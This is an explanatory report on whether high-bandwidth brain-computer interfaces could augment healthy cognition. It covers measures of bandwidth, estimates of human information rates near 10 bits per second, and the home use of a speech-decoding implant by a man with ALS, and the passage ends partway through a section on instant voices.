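# Feasibility of High-Bandwidth Brain-Machine Links for Cognitive Augmentation

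## What is a brain-machine link, and what does "bandwidth" mean?

A brain-machine link is a device that passes information between a brain and a computer without using the muscles or senses. Engineers more often call it a brain-computer interface, or BCI. Some links read from the brain by recording its activity and turning it into commands for a cursor, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice. Others write to the brain through stimulation, which uses electric current, light, magnetic fields or ultrasound to increase or decrease the activity of neurons. Some do both.

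In the 1960s, researchers first tried to turn the activity of monkeys' neurons into commands for outside devices, as Pisarchik, Maksimenko and Hramov (2019) recount in *From Novel Technology to Novel Applications*. The term "brain-computer interface" dates from the early 1970s. Most work with people since then has aimed at restoration, which means giving back an ability lost to injury or illness. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, had worked with more than 30 participants by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage test that can support a request to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, since permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

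Cognitive augmentation has a different aim, which is to raise a healthy person's memory, reasoning, learning or problem-solving above what that person could do before. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly" and that the pair would think as no brain had thought before. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 with a similar union among its long-term goals. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million in funding. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, its founders want to track neurons with ultrasound, helped by proteins that would make the neurons' activity easier to detect. Most of that technology does not yet exist in a form fit for a medical device.

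All these plans require more bandwidth. Engineers, companies and journalists use the word for at least three quantities, which can differ by factors of millions. The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one signal out of the brain.

### From neuron to cursor

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Chemical signals from its neighbours push its voltage up or down, and if the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike. The spike lasts about a thousandth of a second and runs along the neuron's output fibre, releasing chemicals that excite or quieten the next cells. One neuron's spikes all look much the same, so their timing and number carry the information.

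The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, a few millimetres thick, and it handles much of perception, language, planning and voluntary movement. One strip of it, the motor cortex, sends commands for movement. After a spinal injury those commands may no longer reach the muscles, but the motor cortex still produces them, which is why so many implants go there.

An electrode is a small conductor that picks up the voltage of the tissue around it, so its signal depends on where it sits. Electrodes on the scalp, as in an EEG cap, record the average of millions of neurons, distorted by the skull. Electrodes on the surface of the cortex average thousands. Only an electrode inside the cortex can separate out single spikes. *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019), which described Neuralink's early system, gives this as the reason for placing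 electrodes there. Devices therefore fall into three families: non-invasive devices, surface implants and intracortical implants. Electrodes can also work in reverse, sending out a current that makes nearby neurons fire.

Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person with a Neuralink implant in January 2024. Ashlee Vance reports in *The Merge* that a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed fine threads studded with electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex. When Arbaugh intends to move a cursor left, some neurons in the motor cortex fire faster and others slow down. An electrode beside one of these neurons detects a voltage change of some millionths of a volt. A chip amplifies and filters the voltage and measures it about 20,000 times a second, recording each measurement as a ten-digit binary number. Software searches these numbers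 for the sharp jumps that mark spikes, the individual firings of a neuron. A program called the decoder, tuned in practice sessions to match patterns of firing with intended movements, then calculates a direction and speed. The cursor moves, and Arbaugh sees where it went and corrects it.

In Neuralink's early tests, a permissive threshold for detecting spikes, which let through a false spike about every five seconds, worked better than a strict one that discarded real spikes. The software also did not try to identify which neuron produced each spike, so a channel (one recording or stimulating site) is not the same as a neuron. One electrode may pick up several cells, neighbouring electrodes may pick up the same cell, and many pick up no spikes at all. Musk reports that across 19 surgeries in rats, an average of about 46% of channels recorded spikes, with a best case of 70%.

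### What a bit is

A bit is the information a person gains on learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits, so identifying one of four card suits takes 2 bits. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses the example of Twenty Questions, in which the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions carry 20 bits, enough to single out one item among 2²⁰, or about a million.

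An answer carries less information when some possibilities are more likely than others. In English, for example, readers can often guess the rest of a half-finished word. A keyboard with 26 letters and a space would give 4.75 bits per keystroke if every key were equally likely, but the predictability of English reduces this to about 1 bit per character. An expert typist at 120 words a minute makes ten keystrokes a second and therefore produces about 10 bits per second.

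Mistakes lower the figure too. The standard formula in the field comes from the neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues. If a decoder chooses among *V* equally likely options, is right with probability *P*, and spreads its errors evenly over the rest, then each choice conveys

log₂ *V* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂ [(1 − *P*) / (*V* − 1)] bits.

Accuracy alone can be a very misleading measure of how much a decoder communicates. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, imagine a user who may want to say any of 1,000 equally likely words. They compare a decoder that can decode only 50 of the words, but always correctly, with one that can decode all 1,000 and is right half the time. The first conveys 5.6 bits when the user wants one of those 50 words, but that happens only one time in twenty, so it averages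 0.28 bits per intended word. The second averages 3.98 bits, about fourteen times as much, despite its lower accuracy.

### Three meanings of bandwidth

Raw bandwidth is the amount of data per second that a device records from the brain or delivers to it, whether or not the data is useful. Neuralink's implant samples each of its 1,024 electrodes 20,000 times a second, at 10 bits a sample, according to a public challenge in which the company asked engineers for better ways to compress its recordings.

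1,024 × 20,000 × 10 = 204,800,000 bits per second

Recording 1,024 channels at 20,000 samples per second and 10 bits per sample produces about 205 megabits per second, which the company rounds to 200. The chip in the 2019 paper took 19,300 samples per second, which gives 198 megabits. The implant's radio can send only about 1 megabit per second, so about 99.5% of the raw data never leaves the head in its original form. This may lose little useful information, because the chip records each channel at the same rate whether or not there is a spike. A spike lasts about a millisecond, during which the chip records 20 samples, or 200 bits. Reporting only whether each channel had a spike in each millisecond would take 1,024 × 1,000 bits per second, which is about what the radio can carry.

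Decodable information is the part of the recording that a computer can use to tell one brain state from another. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single spike carries about 2 bits. A neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second, so it transmits around 10 bits per second. If each of 1,024 electrodes picked up exactly one neuron, and no neuron repeated information from another, the total would be roughly 10,000 bits per second. Real arrays meet neither condition, so this is a generous upper limit, and it is still 20,000 times smaller than the raw figure.

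Adding channels does not always increase bandwidth. For electrodes on the scalp, *Information Capacity of EEG* (2025) calculates that the gains level off at about 64 to 128 sensors, because additional sensors mostly pick up the same blurred signal. It also calculates that a tenfold increase in the ratio of signal power to noise doubles or triples the information recovered.

The highest rate anyone had decoded from a brain by 2025 came from sheep. Perkins and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, played the animals rapid sequences of pure tones, recorded from the auditory cortex with an implant made by the company Paradromics, and trained a neural network to identify each tone from the recording. The network recovered over 200 bits per second, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This is good evidence of the hardware's capacity, since transcribed speech carries only about 40 bits per second. *Think Fast*,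 Paradromics' own summary, puts the rate at 10 to 20 times what Neuralink's trials have shown, but the two companies' figures measure different things. The sheep figure measures how fast the implant could recover tones that the experimenters had chosen and already knew, while Neuralink's figures measure how fast a person can make a computer do what that person wants.

The task-relevant rate is the number of bits per second by which a person's choices change the outcome of a task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, illustrates this with a keyboard. Pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text. Pressing the same key a little harder, or blinking between keystrokes, adds no information because the text stays the same, even though both involve plenty of neural activity that an implant could record.

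Cursor control is usually measured with a game in which the user clicks on target squares in a grid. On a grid of 1,024 squares, each correct click would convey 10 bits. Arbaugh scored 4.6 bits per second in the first research session and later reached 8.0, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), while the company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The raw data rate, 205 million bits per second, is about 25 million times as high as Arbaugh's 8.0. The score also doesn't rise and fall with the raw data rate. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled back from the brain in the weeks after surgery, and his daily best score fell to about 2. It returned to around 8 after Neuralink changed the recording algorithm, the decoding and the user interface, without adding any electrodes.

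A typing rate in bits per second depends on how many bits each character counts as. A different intracortical implant, which decodes attempted finger movements, let one paralysed user type 110 characters a minute, according to Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. That is 1.8 bits per second at 1 bit per character, but 8.7 if every key is treated as equally likely. Grid scores use the second method, which is fair if the targets are random. A grid score and a typing rate therefore can't be compared until one of them is converted.

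The same three levels apply to writing into the brain. A stimulator may affect thousands of neurons at once but produce only a handful of sensations that the person can tell apart, and even fewer that are useful.

Jiang's main claim is that the three quantities scale differently. Better electrodes help at first by cutting errors and bypassing damaged nerves. After that, speed is increasingly limited by how fast the person can form and confirm the next choice. If so, typing through an implant with a vast number of channels might end up about as fast as talking on the phone. Jiang allows that this could be wrong, because every measurement of human speed so far has gone through the body, and people may form plans or meanings faster than their hands or voice can express them.

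### Restoration, augmentation and a test

Sumner Norman, one of the founders of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", and that the devices that restore lost functions today will create new ones later. This may well be right as a forecast about hardware, but evidence of restoration is not necessarily evidence of augmentation, because the two kinds of user compare the implant with different alternatives.

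Before the operation, Arbaugh used a tablet with a mouth-held stylus, which a caregiver had to put in place. It worked only when Arbaugh was sitting up, and it got in the way of speech. With the implant, Arbaugh could play chess or Civilization VI lying in bed, and used it for 69 hours in one week. Eight bits per second was an enormous gain for Arbaugh, but an able-bodied person with the same implant and score would have had brain surgery to get something slightly slower than a mouse. The gap has since narrowed. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's report that a participant named Nick passed 10 bits per second within a week. That is a remarkable result for someone who cannot use a mouse, and about as good as the 8 to 10 that able-bodied people manage with one.

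A faster cursor also doesn't amount to better thinking. In 1957 Licklider kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. Once the graphs were plotted, he saw the relations in them immediately. He acknowledged that he was a sample of one, but his record shows how a computer can improve a person's thinking without any new route into the head. A machine that did the plotting would have helped him. He wanted tight coupling with the computer and expected to get it through the eyes, hands and voice. He asked for a surface on which person and computer could both draw, a shared wall display, and a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. Ordinary computers now do all of this.

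An implant counts as augmentation only if it gives a healthy person something that a screen, a voice or a keyboard cannot give as well at less risk. An implant that looked up facts would not qualify, because a phone already does that. An implant that passed questions to an AI assistant would not qualify either, unless the speed or privacy of the link changed what the person could do with the answers. An implant that made new memories last longer might qualify, because no screen acts directly on the way the brain stores them. As the AI assistants that people can talk to improve, they leave less for an implant to add.

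The risk half of the test is hard to apply because safety evidence is limited. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed implants that enter the cortex, lie on it or sit in the brain's veins. The published studies report neurological and wound complications around surgery, changes in devices and their materials, and the loss of functions that users had come to depend on. The patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu advises against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

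## How fast do people take in and give out information without an implant?

An implant for a healthy person has to outperform working eyes, hands and voice, so its value depends partly on how fast they are. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue in *Neuron* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, whether the person is typing, playing a video game or memorising cards. They ran no experiments. According to The New York Times (2024), Meister wanted basic figures about the brain for an introductory class and found that nobody had established this one. Zheng doubted the answer at first, but in Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* she recalls checking it against "basically every example in the past century" and finding that it held.

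### Typing and a pack of cards

Zheng and Meister measure the task-relevant rate, so they ignore any difference between two actions that leaves the outcome of the task unchanged. Let *A* stand for the actions a person might take in the next second, and *C* for the task and everything the person has done so far. The information is then

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

where *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The first term covers everything the person might do. The second is the uncertainty left for an observer who knows the task and the history, which amounts to noise. For a typist who copies a manuscript without a mistake, the second term is zero, because anyone holding the manuscript could predict every key. Only the first term remains. For an expert at 120 words a minute, that means ten keystrokes a second at about 1 bit each, or 10 bits per second.

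The estimate of the typist's rate depends heavily on the figure of 1 bit per character. That figure goes back to Claude Shannon's 1951 study of how predictable printed English is, and newer methods give similar values. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measures how well a large language model predicts each token, a chunk of three or four characters, and the result converts to between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives 0.77 for long-form English prose, using a method that needs no language model. That value would lower the typist's rate to 7.7 bits per second. Typists also rely on the predictability of what they copy, and slow down sharply when typing random characters.

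Few people type at 120 words a minute. The New York Times cites a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

The second calculation uses a memory contest called Speed Cards, so it doesn't require an estimate of how predictable English is. Contestants look through a shuffled pack for as long as they like and must later reproduce its order. The first card could be any of 52, the next any of the remaining 51, and so on, which gives 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶. A contestant who gets the whole pack right has therefore taken in about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder looked at the cards for 12.74 seconds.

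226 bits ÷ 12.74 seconds ≈ 18 bits per second

The recall phase began five minutes after the contestant first saw the pack, so the order had to survive in memory for that long.

### From 5 bits per second to 50

"Ten bits per second" is shorthand for a roughly tenfold range. These are Zheng and Meister's main figures:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
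| Pressing the key that matches a flashing lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English, expert | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawings shown for half a second | 30–50 |
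| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Zheng and Meister consider many of these estimates reliable to within a factor of two, but some deserve less trust. The Tetris figure looks like a mistake. They assume 36 possible placements for a piece and three or four pieces a second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second. Their figure of 7 would result from multiplying the placements by the speed before taking the logarithm. The drawings test measured a short burst, and nobody showed that viewers could sustain that rate. Most of its 50 viewers could name two objects out of 16 after half a second, and picking two nouns from a vocabulary of about a thousand takes 20 bits.

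The reading figure assumes that the eye takes in seven to nine letters at a glance and makes four or five glances a second. That is 340 to 540 words a minute, which is faster than average. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second at 1 bit per character.

The two estimates for speech, 13 and 39 bits per second, come from different methods. The lower one assumes 160 words a minute, a comfortable pace for a spoken presentation, with five characters a word and 1 bit a character. The higher one comes from a study of recordings in 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, who multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable. Languages spoken at more syllables per second carry less information in each one, so the product hardly varies.

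The two estimates differ in how much they allow for a listener's ability to guess what comes next. After "knife and", most English speakers expect "fork", so hearing the word gives them almost no new information. Coupé's figure leaves out much of this predictability, so it assigns more information to those sounds than Shannon's 1 bit per character, which allows for it. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) makes the same distinction, giving about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. The second figure comes from work by Bergey and DeDeo, so two separate methods give about 13. It is the better number for comparing speech with typing. Neither figure includes what a listener learns from tone of voice, emotion or the identity of the speaker.

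At 1 bit per character, an average typist produces about 4 bits per second, an expert typist 10 and a speaker 13, while an ordinary reader takes in about 20. People can absorb words faster than they can produce them, especially when they type. An implant that let everyone write at the speed of speech would triple the average typist's output without anyone having to think faster, but dictation software does this too.

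### What the senses take in

The eye works on another scale altogether. Each cone, the type of light-sensitive cell that people use in daylight, produces a voltage with about 100 distinguishable levels and can change it about 20 times a second. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, that allows

20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second

for one cone, and 1.6 billion for the 6 million cones in an eye. The retina compresses this signal before sending it on. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and under strong stimulation each might average 50 spikes a second at 2 bits a spike, so the nerve can carry 100 million bits per second at most. Recordings from guinea pigs suggest a lower figure. Scaled up to the human eye, according to Xie and Alanwar, they give about 10 million.

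Estimates for the other senses are older and rougher. A table from the 1980s lists touch at a million bits per second, hearing at 100,000 and taste at 1,000. Researchers have since measured single nerve fibres from the skin, but no one has produced a modern total for touch.

Zheng and Meister divide what the senses gather by what behaviour uses and call the result the "sifting number":

1,000,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000,000

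In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister describes the brain as sifting a billion bits every second to pull out the ten it will act on. That ratio somewhat overstates what the eye takes in, because a billion bits is the most the cones could transmit if the light changed as fast and as unpredictably as they can follow. Light in real scenes seldom changes that way. Using the lower estimate for the optic nerve would reduce the ratio from 100 million to a million, which is still enormous.

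A more serious doubt is whether the brain discards the rest of the signal. If people retain only what they consciously take in, someone who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Xie and Alanwar cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has already received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. The brain may learn from some of that data without the child being able to report it.

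Zheng and Meister answer with a well-known experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that fact perfectly takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example covers a single statistic of a very dull environment, so it doesn't limit how much a child can pick up about faces, animals or the way objects fall. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could exceed their rate, though they know of no convincing account of how.

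### The "Musk illusion"

Elon Musk has described Neuralink's long-term purpose as symbiosis with AI and gave the reason in a 2018 interview: "we have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers." Many people share the feeling that far more goes on in their heads than they can express through speech or their hands. Zheng and Meister call this feeling the "Musk illusion".

Zheng and Meister think people overestimate how much they think at once, much as they overestimate how much they see. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, but a whole room seems sharp and colourful because the detail is there wherever people look. Similarly, a person could do or think any one of about a thousand things (2¹⁰) in the next second. These come one at a time, but because each is available, they all seem to be happening at once.

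From this they predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes were used, and that a telephone would work just as well. Phone networks compress speech to between 4,750 and 23,850 bits per second and keep it intelligible, according to figures that Xie and Alanwar collect. Even the lowest of these rates is more than a hundred times the 39 bits per second that speech conveys, so a phone has more than enough capacity.

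Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, takes a similar view. He told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

### Movements nobody decides to make

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister's estimate left out the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said counting those signals would produce a "vastly higher bit rate", but he called their argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight".

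Sauerbrei and J. A. Pruszynski developed the objection in a 2025 comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the central nervous system's neurons and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Xie and Alanwar accept this and apply the 10 bits only to language, reading and deliberate choice. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, notes the dispute but still bases a speculative theory of memory on the contrast between fast senses and slow behaviour. These later papers keep the number, and the dispute is over how much of the brain's work it describes.

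The correction matters little for Musk's purpose, because people have no reason to send an AI assistant the signals that keep them balanced. It matters more for an implant that controls a robotic arm, because the arm has to make many small adjustments that its user never thinks about.

Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, puts a number on the body's side of this. In Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the calculation takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each only 10 positions, and samples them 10 times a second:

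14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This is how much information it would take to describe a posture if every joint moved independently and unpredictably, not a count of decisions. Someone walking across a room moves nearly all of these joints, but the hips, knees and ankles move together in a pattern an observer could mostly predict, and the person has decided little more than to cross the room. Angle also doesn't present the sum as a refutation. If the body can adopt far more postures per second than the mind can choose between, then the mind limits the body, which is the reverse of Musk's complaint.

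Angle disagrees with Zheng and Meister about what follows for implants. Zheng and Meister point out that most paralysed people can hear and speak, and could steer a robot with a few spoken commands. Angle replies that such a person might want to feel in control of the movement, and gives an imagined fairground game as an example. A screen shows a cat or a dog, and the player responds by throwing a basketball into the left or right hoop, a choice that takes one bit. A robot could make the throw when the player says "left", but the player would miss what makes the game worth playing.

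A slow output may still require a precise sensor. A speed camera needs a sharp picture of a car to read its number plate, although the plate holds only 8 bits per character. An implant may likewise have to record a great deal of neural activity to find the few bits that express a choice. This argument suits Angle's company, which sells high-data-rate implants, but the logic is sound. It supports building better sensors but gives no reason to expect faster thought.

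### Could thought run faster than the body shows?

All the rates in the table were measured through the body, so they don't rule out the faster inner stream that Jiang considers possible. Meister told The Transmitter that the fingers and larynx do not tightly limit output, because people take in information at about the same rate as they give it out.

Zheng and Meister's clearest example is solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. At a 2023 competition, Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled cube for 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in about seven more. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so Cherry took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second while his hands had little to do. If movement were the main constraint, he should have needed much less time to study the cube than to solve it. Other competitors also divide their time about equally between the two.

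This is good evidence that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, but it is weaker evidence about thought in general, because the cube and the cards both require the person to memorise what they see. Neither score would include a passing thought that leaves no memory. Zheng and Meister try to measure thought more directly with Twenty Questions, where a player thinks of an item within a few seconds and doesn't have to move. At 20 bits an item, that again comes to 10 bits per second or less. But this counts only the item the player settled on, not the others that came to mind.

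They have better support in the evidence that people think about one thing at a time. A person who faces two tasks at once consistently starts the second one late. A guest at a party can follow only one of the many conversations. Chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, even though examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each would greatly narrow the gap between the rates of thought and sensory input, but people don't seem to think that way.

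The cause of the bottleneck in human information processing is unknown. A shortage of neurons is unlikely to be the reason, since a realistic simulation of simple decision-making needs only about 2,000 of them, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Without knowing the cause, engineers can't tell where an implant should go to bypass the bottleneck, and sceptics can't show that no suitable place exists.

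Jiang gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that the inner stream is very fast. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but the frequencies of their electrical rhythms barely changed. One proposed explanation is that the proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals, so commands to the muscles have to arrive on a similar schedule whatever the size of the brain. A brain that evolved to control such a body would have had little use for plans that ran thousands of times faster than the body could move. This makes an enormous hidden reserve of speed less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a gain of two or three times, and brain rhythms don't measure how many choices a person can make in a second.

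People hold some things in mind that they can't put into words quickly, or at all. Xie and Alanwar describe a parlour game in which one player draws a picture from another's description, and the drawing always differs from the original. Describing a face can also damage the memory of it. In a replication across 22 laboratories, witnesses who described a face 20 minutes after seeing it on video did 16 percentage points worse at identifying it later. When witnesses described it straight away, the drop was only 4 points.

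Findings like these show that words are a poor format for some memories. They don't show that thought is fast, because a person may have built up the memory of a face over years. If an implant could one day copy out such an image in a second, it would exceed 10 bits per second for that second by reading information the person had stored slowly. This is probably the most promising gap in Zheng and Meister's argument, although how much detail a mental image contains is uncertain. A 1970 report described a person who could memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots well enough to combine it, on a later day, with a second pattern seen through the other eye. That would have required taking in roughly 100 bits per second. No one has published a supporting result since, and champions at memorising binary digits take in 5 bits per second.

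In a direct test, someone with an implant would have to make independent, correct choices at several times the pace of speech, and afterwards recognise them as the choices they meant to make. The best cursor scores so far, around 10 bits per second, are within the range people reach with their hands and voices, so they are consistent with either view.

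## How well do today's implants read what a person intends?

People can speak faster than they can type, so an implant that decodes attempted speech has the best chance of matching what a healthy body can do. The best-documented example is a man with ALS, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023, aged 45, he joined BrainGate2, a long-running American trial of implants for people with paralysis, where researchers call him T15. He could still move his eyes and, a little, his neck, but only practised listeners could understand his speech. He communicated 6.8 words a minute through one of these listeners and typed 6.3 with a mouse steered by head movements. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly two years of his life with an implant.

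### From attempted speech to text

Surgeons placed four arrays in the part of T15's motor cortex that controls speech. Each array has 64 needle-like electrodes, 1.5 millimetres long, for a total of 256. Wires run from the arrays to two sockets that pass through the skin, and a caregiver connects the sockets to a cart with four computers.

When T15 tries to say a sentence, the computers first condense the signal. They measure the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second, keep only the frequencies at which spikes show up, and reduce the data to two numbers per electrode, or 512 in total, every 20 milliseconds. One is the number of times the voltage crossed a threshold, and the other is the power of the signal.

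A neural network then converts these numbers into probabilities for phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language ("ship" has three). Every 80 milliseconds, the network gives a probability to each of 39 phonemes of American English, to silence, and to a "blank" that adds no phoneme. Because T15 can't make the sounds clearly, nobody can tell exactly when he was attempting each one. The network is therefore trained only to produce the right phonemes in the right order, and it can put blanks between them.

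Next, a language model, which holds statistics on how words follow one another, searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits the phoneme probabilities. Words appear on the screen as T15 tries to speak, with a lag of about a fifth of a second. When he stops, the computers go over the whole sentence again with a fuller language model, and a large language model helps to choose among the candidate sentences. This last step usually takes about 1.8 seconds, or five for sentences of 20 words or more. A synthetic voice modelled on T15's voice before his illness can then read the sentence aloud.

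The language model supplies much of the information needed to decode a sentence, because much of any English sentence is predictable. Picking one of 39 equally likely phonemes would take log₂ 39, or 5.3 bits, but the brain signal has to provide only what the language model can't predict. However, mistakes come out as fluent English, which makes them harder to spot than gibberish. One decoded sentence that T15 marked as incorrect was a request for access to "the premium waters for the anna doll".

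The relation between firing and phonemes also changes from day to day. Whenever T15 confirms that a sentence is right, the software uses it to keep training the network while he talks. As a result, he needs to read out at most 20 practice sentences in the morning, and often none. After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes still picked up spikes.

### Accuracy in tests and at home

T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences, or 1.96 million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. Once the trial's rules let his caregivers start the system without a researcher present, he used it on 364 of 397 days.

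In tests, he tried to say sentences shown on a screen, and the newest version of the decoder got 99.2% of the words right. At home, 53.3% of his sentences were exactly right without correction. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, meaning roughly two-thirds or more of the words were right. He marked the remaining sentences, nearly 8% or about 14,000, as wrong.

The gap is smaller than these percentages suggest, because one bad word spoils a whole sentence. T15's sentences averaged 10.7 words. If every word had a 99.2% chance of being right, independently of the others, then

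0.992^10.7 ≈ 0.92

so about 92% of sentences would be perfect. By the same arithmetic, 53% perfect sentences means that about 94% of the words were right. This is only a rough conversion, since sentences vary in length and errors tend to cluster, but it puts everyday accuracy several points below the test score and nowhere near half.

Part of the difference comes from how T15 spoke. At first he voiced the words as well as he could, at about 30 words a minute. Later he switched to mouthing them silently, which tired him less, and his speed rose above 50. When Card and colleagues tested both methods, voiced speech gave over 99% accuracy at 31 words a minute and silent speech gave 96.5% at 50. The headline accuracy therefore comes from voiced speech, while the everyday speed comes from silent speech. T15 also used an older decoder for most of the period, sometimes strung several sentences together,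 and rated the output strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error.

His speed rose by more than half when he switched to silent speech, with the same electrodes in the same places. Much of the earlier limit therefore came from the effort of pushing out air with weak muscles, since a decoder can decode attempted speech only as fast as the user attempts it.

### How fast is 56 words a minute?

At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, T15's average comes to

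56 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 4.7 bits per second

Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, or 13 bits per second on the same scale, so the implant gives him a little over a third of the speed of ordinary speech. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure for conversation and puts typing on a phone at 36 words a minute. The table compares these speeds with those of other ways of producing text, without adjusting for mistakes.

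| Way of producing text | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| T15's head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Implant, attempted handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant, attempted finger typing (BrainGate) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Phone, able-bodied user | 36 | 3.0 |
| Implant, imagined finger typing (Neuralink) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Keyboard, average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Implant, attempted speech at home (T15) | 56 | 4.7 |
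| Implant, attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

T15 now writes about nine times as fast as he could with the head mouse, and slightly faster than the average person types on a keyboard.

Speed also matters less over a whole day than in a single sentence. At 56 words a minute, 1.96 million words take about 580 hours, or about 15% of the time the system was running. The rest of the time, T15 was doing something else, such as using his computer or correcting text, or the system was idle. An infinitely fast decoder would therefore have saved him at most 580 hours.

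The handwriting result came from Francis Willett and colleagues, who decoded a paralysed man's attempts to write letters with a pen. The different curves of the letters were easier for the decoder to tell apart than straight movements towards keys. A table in the blog Live in the Future lists the rate as 90 characters a minute, with 5.9% of the characters wrong. Two years later, Willett's group decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute from a 125,000-word vocabulary, but got 23.8% of the words wrong.

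Speech decoders have not become faster since 2023, at least on these figures, but they have become far more accurate, and a user can now rely on one at home. Jayalath and colleagues compared systems by estimating what share of the information in everyday spoken words each could convey, ignoring speed. A 50-word system from 2021 scores under 5%, Willett's large-vocabulary system 72%, and an earlier version of T15's decoder, from 2024, almost 94%. Most of that rise came from larger vocabularies, since the 50-word decoders already recognised their few words well. Small vocabularies do better if the user mainly needs to ask for care. A 50-word version of Willett's system scores 6% on everyday speech but 40% on a core vocabulary designed for people who can't speak.

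Neuralink says participants type 40 words a minute by imagining moving their fingers over a keyboard, Tesla North reports. The company's new speech-decoding trial, VOICE, aims for 140, close to the speed of conversation. T15's results make that look plausible for someone who can attempt to speak that fast, but ALS may prevent many of the people who need the device from doing so.

### Instant voices and inner speech

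A decoder that waits for the end of a sentence can use later words to correct earlier ones. But the delay makes conversation awkward because other people start talking before the synthesized voice does. A sentence read out by a machine also loses the speaker's emphasis.

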